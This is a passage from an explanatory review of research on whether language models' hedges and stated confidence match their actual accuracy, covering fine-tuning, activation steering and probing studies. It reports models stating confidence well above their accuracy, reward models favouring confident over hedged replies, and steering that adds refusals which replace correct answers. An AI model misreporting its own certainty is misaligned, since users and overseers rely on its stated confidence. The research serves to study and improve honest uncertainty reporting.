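The choice of hedges also mattered little. The cMFG was 0.80 both with a different list (including "doubtful", "maybe" and "good chance") and when the training data switched between the two lists at random. A model can therefore learn several vocabularies for the same levels of agreement, much as GPT-3 learned to use people's names as confidence labels.

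Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number instead of a hedge. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, slightly above the 0.78 for hedges in the sentence. The number comes from an extra component that predicts the sampling agreement from the model's internal activations for a question and answer, so the model doesn't write a percentage itself. The result suggests that words and numbers are about equally easy to train, but it doesn't show that a trained model would write a percentage that matches its hedge.

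### Does the match hold on new questions?

The training transferred well to two other sets of factual questions. OLMo 2 13B, trained only on PopQA, scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA when it put the hedge within the sentence. These sets differ from PopQA in style and difficulty, but all three consist of questions with short factual answers. Eikema and colleagues did not test dialogue or long answers.

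According to Eikema and colleagues, Band and co-authors used summaries of sampled answers, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in 2024 to train models to hedge several claims in one long answer. Band and co-authors wanted the wording to match how often claims are correct, not the model's own uncertainty.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes another attempt, using Qwen3-8B. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, calculated the model's semantic uncertainty and sorted the questions into five levels. GPT-5 and three other commercial models then wrote sentences for each level, from firm statements to refusals. Matching 40 sentences to each question gave 8,000 training examples.

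Unlike in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the prompt for writing the sentences included the correct answer, so Qwen3-8B learned to give correct answers with a hedge based on its uncertainty about its own, possibly different, answers. The training could therefore change the model's answers as well as its hedging.

The next table compares the trained model's wording with the correct answers. None of the test questions appeared in training.

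| Version of Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Request to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Trained, plain prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

The training used questions from SimpleQA, but it helped much more on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, than on new SimpleQA questions. On SimpleQA, asking the untrained model to hedge worked better than the training. One reason may be that the training target, semantic uncertainty, had an ECE of 0.486 on SimpleQA, so wording that followed it closely would still have been badly calibrated. Transfer to one new dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same training will work on the next.

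Training a model to report its own consistency can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a preregistered attempt with Gemma 3 4B that had a negative result. A later change, which was not part of the original plan, improved the result.

### A direction for hedged wording

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a feature of the output. They can then shift the activations along that direction, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes.

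*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* studies hedging in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It prompted the models to express uncertainty, then selected the questions that drew the most and the least hedging. For each layer, it averaged the activations at the last token of the question within each group and subtracted the low-hedging average from the high-hedging one. Adding the resulting direction made replies more hedged, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction calculated on TriviaQA also worked on two other datasets.

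Hedging correlated only moderately with semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals may partly explain the low value on PopQA, where the model declined to answer 43% of the questions. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because all its replies mean the same thing.

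The researchers then steered replies they predicted would be false. They added more of the hedging direction when semantic uncertainty exceeded the usual level of hedging for that question by more. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
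| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Steering reduced confident errors, but for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, about two thirds of the reduction came from refusals rather than hedged answers. Some of the extra refusals replaced correct answers.

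Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations in random directions, as a control, also reduced confident errors, but by less than shifting them in the hedging direction. On Natural Questions, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% and 19.0% respectively, so most of the improvement there did not depend on the hedging direction.

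Steering also raised the average correlation between hedging and semantic entropy, from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers used semantic uncertainty to decide how much hedging to add, so a higher correlation was likely. The result shows that the wording can be adjusted separately, but not that the model itself matches its hedging to its uncertainty.

### When a model forms its confidence

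A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or compute it as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer with one of several phrases. At the line break, the model has processed its answer but can't yet have processed the request.

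Steering at the line break changed the phrase the model later chose, but the same steering one token later had no effect. Copying activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model from using parts of the text when it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant token. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking the irrelevant token changed about 10%. These results support the idea that the model stores a judgment right after its answer, though the researchers add that other routes may also contribute.

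This judgment is not just a copy of the token probabilities. Several measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing activations just before the answer, where the model calculates the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better at detecting errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

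The line break played the same role when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, so words and numbers may draw on the same stored judgment. If they do, a large disagreement between them would be more likely to arise when the model turns that judgment into text. This is a guess, because the experiment did not compare the two formats answer by answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted both its stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure of confidence. They also predicted variation in each measure that the other could not explain. The paper describes both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation. However, the same activations only weakly predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.59.

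### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained linear predictors, called probes, on the activations of open models. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

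The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar infer that the model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem that a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. If two of a model's activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second are perpendicular, but their outputs are identical. Unrelated directions are also usually close to perpendicular when there are thousands of activations. Measuring the correlation between the confidence and accuracy probes' outputs on the same questions would test the claim more directly.

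Miao and Ungar also tested whether answering a question interferes with reporting confidence. In the first condition, the model rated its confidence that it would answer correctly, without answering. In the second, it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They then compared the directions for high confidence and high accuracy, this time calculated from averages. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 in the first condition and fell as low as −0.63 in the second. These extremes come from different layers, but in the second condition the similarity was negative at every layer. The result suggests that asking for an answer and a rating together can make the rating worse. However, the conditions also differ in what the model rates, which is a future answer in the first and an answer it is writing in the second.

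They then built a two-step method that estimates accuracy from the activations and then, in a separate run, steers the stated confidence to match that estimate. It improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Training the accuracy probe required questions with known answers, so the improvement does not come from the model's self-knowledge alone.

### Lower confidence is not always more informative

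Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured the model's preference for high numbers again.

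They focused on cases where the model favored high numbers much more after its own wrong answer than after the correct one, and traced which components produced the difference. Within each model, a small group of components in the middle and later layers appeared on several datasets. Removing the most important connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers in these cases.

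At the best settings, steering the top ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

For Llama, much of this improvement may come from lowering every number to about the same level. The researchers also report the Brier score, the squared error that Lin and colleagues used with GPT-3. A model that is right 20% of the time and always writes 20 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The steered Llama had an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.161. Slightly weaker steering gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that the stronger setting removed useful differences in confidence between answers.

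### Habits, rewards or separate processes?

One proposed cause of the mismatch is the training text. Most factual text states its claims without hedges, so a model trained to predict it may also leave them out, even when the model is uncertain. The prompting and training results fit this explanation, because models hedged more informatively after an instruction, and Eikema and colleagues needed only about 2.5 hours of fine-tuning per model on a single processor to change how it hedged. These experiments show that the default is easy to change, but not that it came from the original training text. Testing that would require training models on versions of the text with different amounts of hedging.

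Another possible cause is that developers reward a confident style. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored hedged replies far below plain ones. In Miao and Ungar's results, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave average confidences between 45% and 52% on four datasets, while the instruction-tuned version averaged about 88% before steering. The confidence direction from the base model still worked in the tuned one, where strong steering moved the average to as low as 11% or as high as 96%. Further training seems to have raised the usual level of stated confidence without removing the mechanism that adjusts it.

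*MetaFaith* compares three versions of Tülu 3 8B from successive training stages. The first was trained on example replies, the second also on people's or models' preferences between replies, and the third also with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Their average cMFG was 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 with a plain prompt, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best prompts. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to hedge, but these differences are very small. The results do not show that preference training made this model's wording less faithful, and the wording was already unfaithful before that stage.

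The steering experiments give the strongest support to the third explanation, that models produce answers and reports of confidence through partly separate processes. In Gemma 3 27B, changing activations after the answer altered the reported confidence, while changing them just before the answer did not. Separate processes can explain why words or numbers differ from token probabilities. They don't explain why the reports are usually too high, which could still come from habit or rewards. Researchers could distinguish those two causes by training copies of one base model with reward models that differ only in how they score hedges, then comparing the copies' wording and stored confidence signals.
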